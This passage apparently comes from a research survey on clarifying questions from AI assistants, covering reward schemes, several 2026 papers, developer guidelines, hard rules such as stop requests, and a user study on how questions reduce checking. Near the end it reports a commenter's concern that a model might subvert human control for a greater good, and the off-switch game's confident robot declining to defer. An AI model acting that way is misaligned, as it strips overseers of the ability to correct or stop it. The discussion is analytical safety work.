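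In each of three rounds, they generated 192 conversations per question, found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all interpretations, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. Training on the highest-scoring conversations overall would have rewarded lucky guesses, just as deleting a folder without asking looks perfect in the nine cases out of ten where the user wanted it deleted.

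The table gives results for ambiguous questions from two data sets. In AmbigQA the assistant answers from memory, and in PACIFIC it answers from a financial document that the user cannot see. All the assistants use Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

| Assistant | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA accuracy | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to weigh the costs step by step | −20.1 | 16.4 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
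| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Always asks first | −9.6 | 16.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Trained on whole conversations | 6.6 | 19.9 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Trained, with the best moves chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 23.1 | 65.2 | 73.9 |

The trained assistant also asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose. On AmbigQA it asked 55% of the time with no penalty, 43% when α was 2 and 18% when α was 20, and it adjusted sensibly to penalties not used in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model without this training, asked more often as the penalty rose. But the trained assistant was less good at choosing which questions to drop. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change in only 45% of the AmbigQA cases where the best policy changed.

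The reward contains no term for harm. Deleting a folder would score zero, the same as a wrong answer about basketball. The assistant therefore learns when asking a question improves its answers, but not when a mistake would be unusually bad. A developer could add such a term, but would have to assign a number to the harm.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the clarifier, to question users while an agent handles simulated customer-service tasks. After each action by the agent, the clarifier can ask a question or stay silent. Its reward for a question is the increase in the log probability it gives to a written statement of the user's true goal, averaged over the statement's tokens, and its reward for silence is zero. During training, the simulated user reveals information only in response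 to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn the reward with vague ones.

In the folder example, a fully trusted answer gets a reward of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, when the user wants deletion and ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, when she does not. A trusted answer removes all the log loss, so the average reward equals the loss calculated earlier, which was 0.325 for the correct 90/10 prior and 0.470 for a 99/1 prior. An overconfident model therefore gains more from asking than a calibrated one, which is useful, but this requires the program to have access to each user's true goal. The reward also doesn't depend on the stakes, so it stays at 0.325 whether an unwanted deletion loses 9 or 0.5, although deleting without asking is better in the second case.

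Averaged over five agents, task success was 27.3% with the trained clarifier, 23.6% with no clarifier and 23.0% with a larger, untrained one. The trained clarifier added only 0.3 steps per task. For one agent, Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. That agent's success was 15.4% with no questions, 13.2% with this reward and 17.8% with information-gain training. These are small differences on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Telling the same agent the complete goal at the start raised its success only to 18%, so most of its failures had causes other than not knowing the goal.

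*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) changes how the assistant uses its beliefs without changing its weights. The method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. For a possible question, it simulates how a user with each of these wishes would answer, updates the scores, and estimates how good the assistant's best action would be afterwards. The assistant asks if this value, minus the burden on the user of reading and answering, exceeds the value of acting now. The folder calculation, with 0.80 for asking and 0 for deleting, is a small example of this comparison.

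If the user can correct the assistant after it acts, acting also produces information, so REVOIR asks fewer questions. This is sensible when the risk is a wrong answer to a trivia question, but it would be a mistake when the risk is a permanent deletion, unless the assistant's estimate of the reward includes the loss that no correction can undo.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but used one eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised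 information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more often. Ordinary reasoning models rarely asked, and asked even less with more reasoning effort.

All these users were simulated, and the prior still comes from a language model. REVOIR used five proposed wishes in the question-answering tests. If each independent proposal had a 1% chance of being a particular rare wish, that wish would be among the five only about 5% of the time. When it is missing, the simulation shows no benefit from asking about it. The scores also measure how well a wish fits the conversation, not how common it is, so two equally fitting readings of "clean up this folder" could receive the same weight even if nine times as many users intend one of them.

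### Whose labels count

A developer who trains on human comparisons can weight them so that the annotator pool resembles the users. Suppose 80% of annotators but 50% of users work at large firms, and that 95% of people at large firms and 60% of everyone else want deletion. Without weights, 88% of annotators want deletion. Giving each large-firm annotator a weight of 0.625 and each of the others 2.5 lowers this to 77.5%, which is the share among users.

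Weighting makes the estimate noisier. With these weights, 1,000 comparisons contain about as much information as 640 from a balanced pool. If a group makes up 1% of annotators and 10% of users, ten of every thousand annotators determine the prior for a tenth of the users. Weighting can't help a group with no annotators, such as people aged 65 and over in the survey of InstructGPT's contractors.

Weights also correct only the average. The assistant would still assume 77.5% for people at large firms, when 95% is right for them. Separate preference models for the two groups would preserve both figures. The assistant would still have to average them at the first request, because its four words do not reveal where someone works, but any evidence about the workplace would then move the estimate in the right direction.

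The developer should average the groups' predicted shares and not their scores, because a group's Bradley-Terry scores spread further apart the more its members agree. Suppose a group with 80% of users votes 65 to 35 for deleting files, and a group with the other 20% votes 95 to 5 for keeping them. Deletion wins 53% of all votes, but the average score, weighted by group size, is 0.09 higher for keeping the files. This result is reasonable if the smaller group agrees more because its members have more to lose. Otherwise it gives them too much influence, and comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases.

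The evidence for using group information is modest. Parappan and Henao's group adjustments made a reward model better calibrated and slightly more accurate, but their results do not show whether an assistant trained on its scores would ask more often.

### Written instructions

Developers also write documents that describe how an assistant should handle unclear requests. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions "as appropriate".

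The first part of this guidance does not require an accurate prior. An assistant that is 99.9% sure the user wants deletion can still recognise that deleting would be bad if she wanted something else, as long as it considers that possibility. The second part does depend on the prior, because an assistant that trusts its own estimate will rarely think it should ask.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists another on 29 October, so the current wording on intent may differ.

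Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its Claude models. It defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions", as opposed to naive instruction-following. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because training a narrow behaviour often changes a model more broadly. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a model trained to ask before every deletion might learn to avoid blame rather than to protect files.

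Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. OpenAI has released the prompts it uses to test its models against the Model Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*), so outsiders can run the same tests. In Sturgeon and colleagues' independent benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often asked for missing information, but the benchmark could not show whether written instructions were the reason. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the passage about intent and one without, and comparing how often each asks for missing information when given the same requests.

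Instructions may also change what an assistant does without changing what it believes. In Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip tests, evidence in the prompt outweighed explicit statements. A developer who wants an assistant to believe that 10% of users want their files kept may therefore do better to include examples of such users than to state the figure.

### Rules that ignore the prior

Some rules, such as "always ask before permanently deleting files", depend on an event that software can detect rather than on what the assistant believes. If every user wants deletion, this rule loses 0.1 per request. If one user in ten does not, and the assistant is too confident to ask without the rule, it gains 0.80. The rule therefore helps on average if more than one in nine of the requests that the assistant feels sure about are of the second kind. The developer needs only a rough idea of how often the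 assistant is overconfident to justify the rule.

OpenAI applies a rule like this to payments. According to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, an agent that shops through ChatGPT Wallet cannot complete a purchase until the user has reviewed the merchant, the items and the total, and approved them with a biometric check. The agent never sees the real card details. It needs the user's approval even if it is certain that the user wants the items.

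Honouring a request to stop is the most important rule of this kind. Anthropic does not want Claude to undermine appropriate human oversight, such as an authorised person's instruction to stop an action, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot that is confident enough has no reason to defer to the human. Anthropic gives this rule because training is imperfect, and a model could have harmful values or mistaken views that no one has noticed. Anthropic still lets a model disagree with an instruction, as long as the model does not undermine oversight.

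Safety should arguably depend mostly on these rules. The arguments of Neth and Arbital count against relying on the prior for safety, and Carey's examples show the need for an off switch that works even when the prior is wrong. With such a switch, the developer can fit the prior to her users to make the system more useful, and a mistake in the prior leads to an unnecessary question or some wasted work rather than an irreversible loss.

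The argument is strongest for rules that software outside the network enforces. A rule that the network learns from examples is also a trained behaviour, so it can fail in unfamiliar situations for the same reasons a prior can. The assistant also has to recognise when a rule applies. If its rule is to ask before deleting a file, it will not ask before overwriting one unless it counts that as deletion. A stop request protects a user only if she can make it in time, so a developer needs a separate rule for actions that finish before anyone notices.

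A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* objects to combining hard constraints with broader aims. The commenter thinks that a model trained to have long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good, even with those constraints. Developers could then no longer treat a refusal to cooperate as a clear warning sign, because a model with complicated goals might have many reasons to refuse. The commenter suggests that a model that only follows its current instructions may have less of this problem. But such a model still needs a prior to interpret ambiguous instructions such as "clean up".

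### What more questions cost

Most of these methods make an assistant ask more often, and some of the extra questions do harm. On test questions with only one meaning, Berant and colleagues found that an assistant that always asked first was less accurate than one that answered directly (31.9 against 35.6 on AmbigQA, and 68.9 against 71.5 on PACIFIC). These scores don't count the user's time. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on how many questions their clarifier could ask, success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit and then stopped improving or fell. They attribute this to redundant dialogue distracting the agent. Earlier simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested the same trade-off, since a robot with too much uncertainty produced less value.

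Questions can also make people check the result less carefully. For *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then received a recommendation of about 200 words that the researchers had prepared in advance. For each participant, one of the three recommendations met every stated requirement, and the other two each broke one, for example by planning a two-week installation when the user had a one-week deadline. The recommendations always matched the preferences people had given in their answers.

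| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied, although they did not report trusting the assistant more. Both groups accepted correct recommendations more often than faulty ones, by about the same margin (22 and 24 points), which suggests that the questions made people more accepting in general but no worse at telling the two apart. Fewer of the people who had answered questions described the planted fault in writing (30% against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

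People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it lay elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have regarded a topic as settled once they had discussed it, or that a recommendation tailored to their answers looked right at a glance. The experiment could not separate these explanations. Participants also did not have to live with their choices, and people might check more carefully before having a lock installed on their own door.

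One of the five statistics Wängberg and colleagues use is the probability that a person correctly rejects a harmful action, which they treat as fixed. If the study's rates held more widely, asking a question would lower that probability from 61% to 48%, so the question would have to prevent a quarter of the faults to keep the number of accepted faults the same. The study could not measure whether questions prevent faults, because the researchers had planted the faults.

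Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system itself recheck the parts of an answer it has discussed with the user, since people are least likely to find mistakes there. They also suggest prompting users to compare the result with their requirements before accepting it. In the folder example, the assistant would list the files it is about to remove after the user confirms that she wants files deleted. That adds a second interruption, so it makes most sense when the files cannot be restored.
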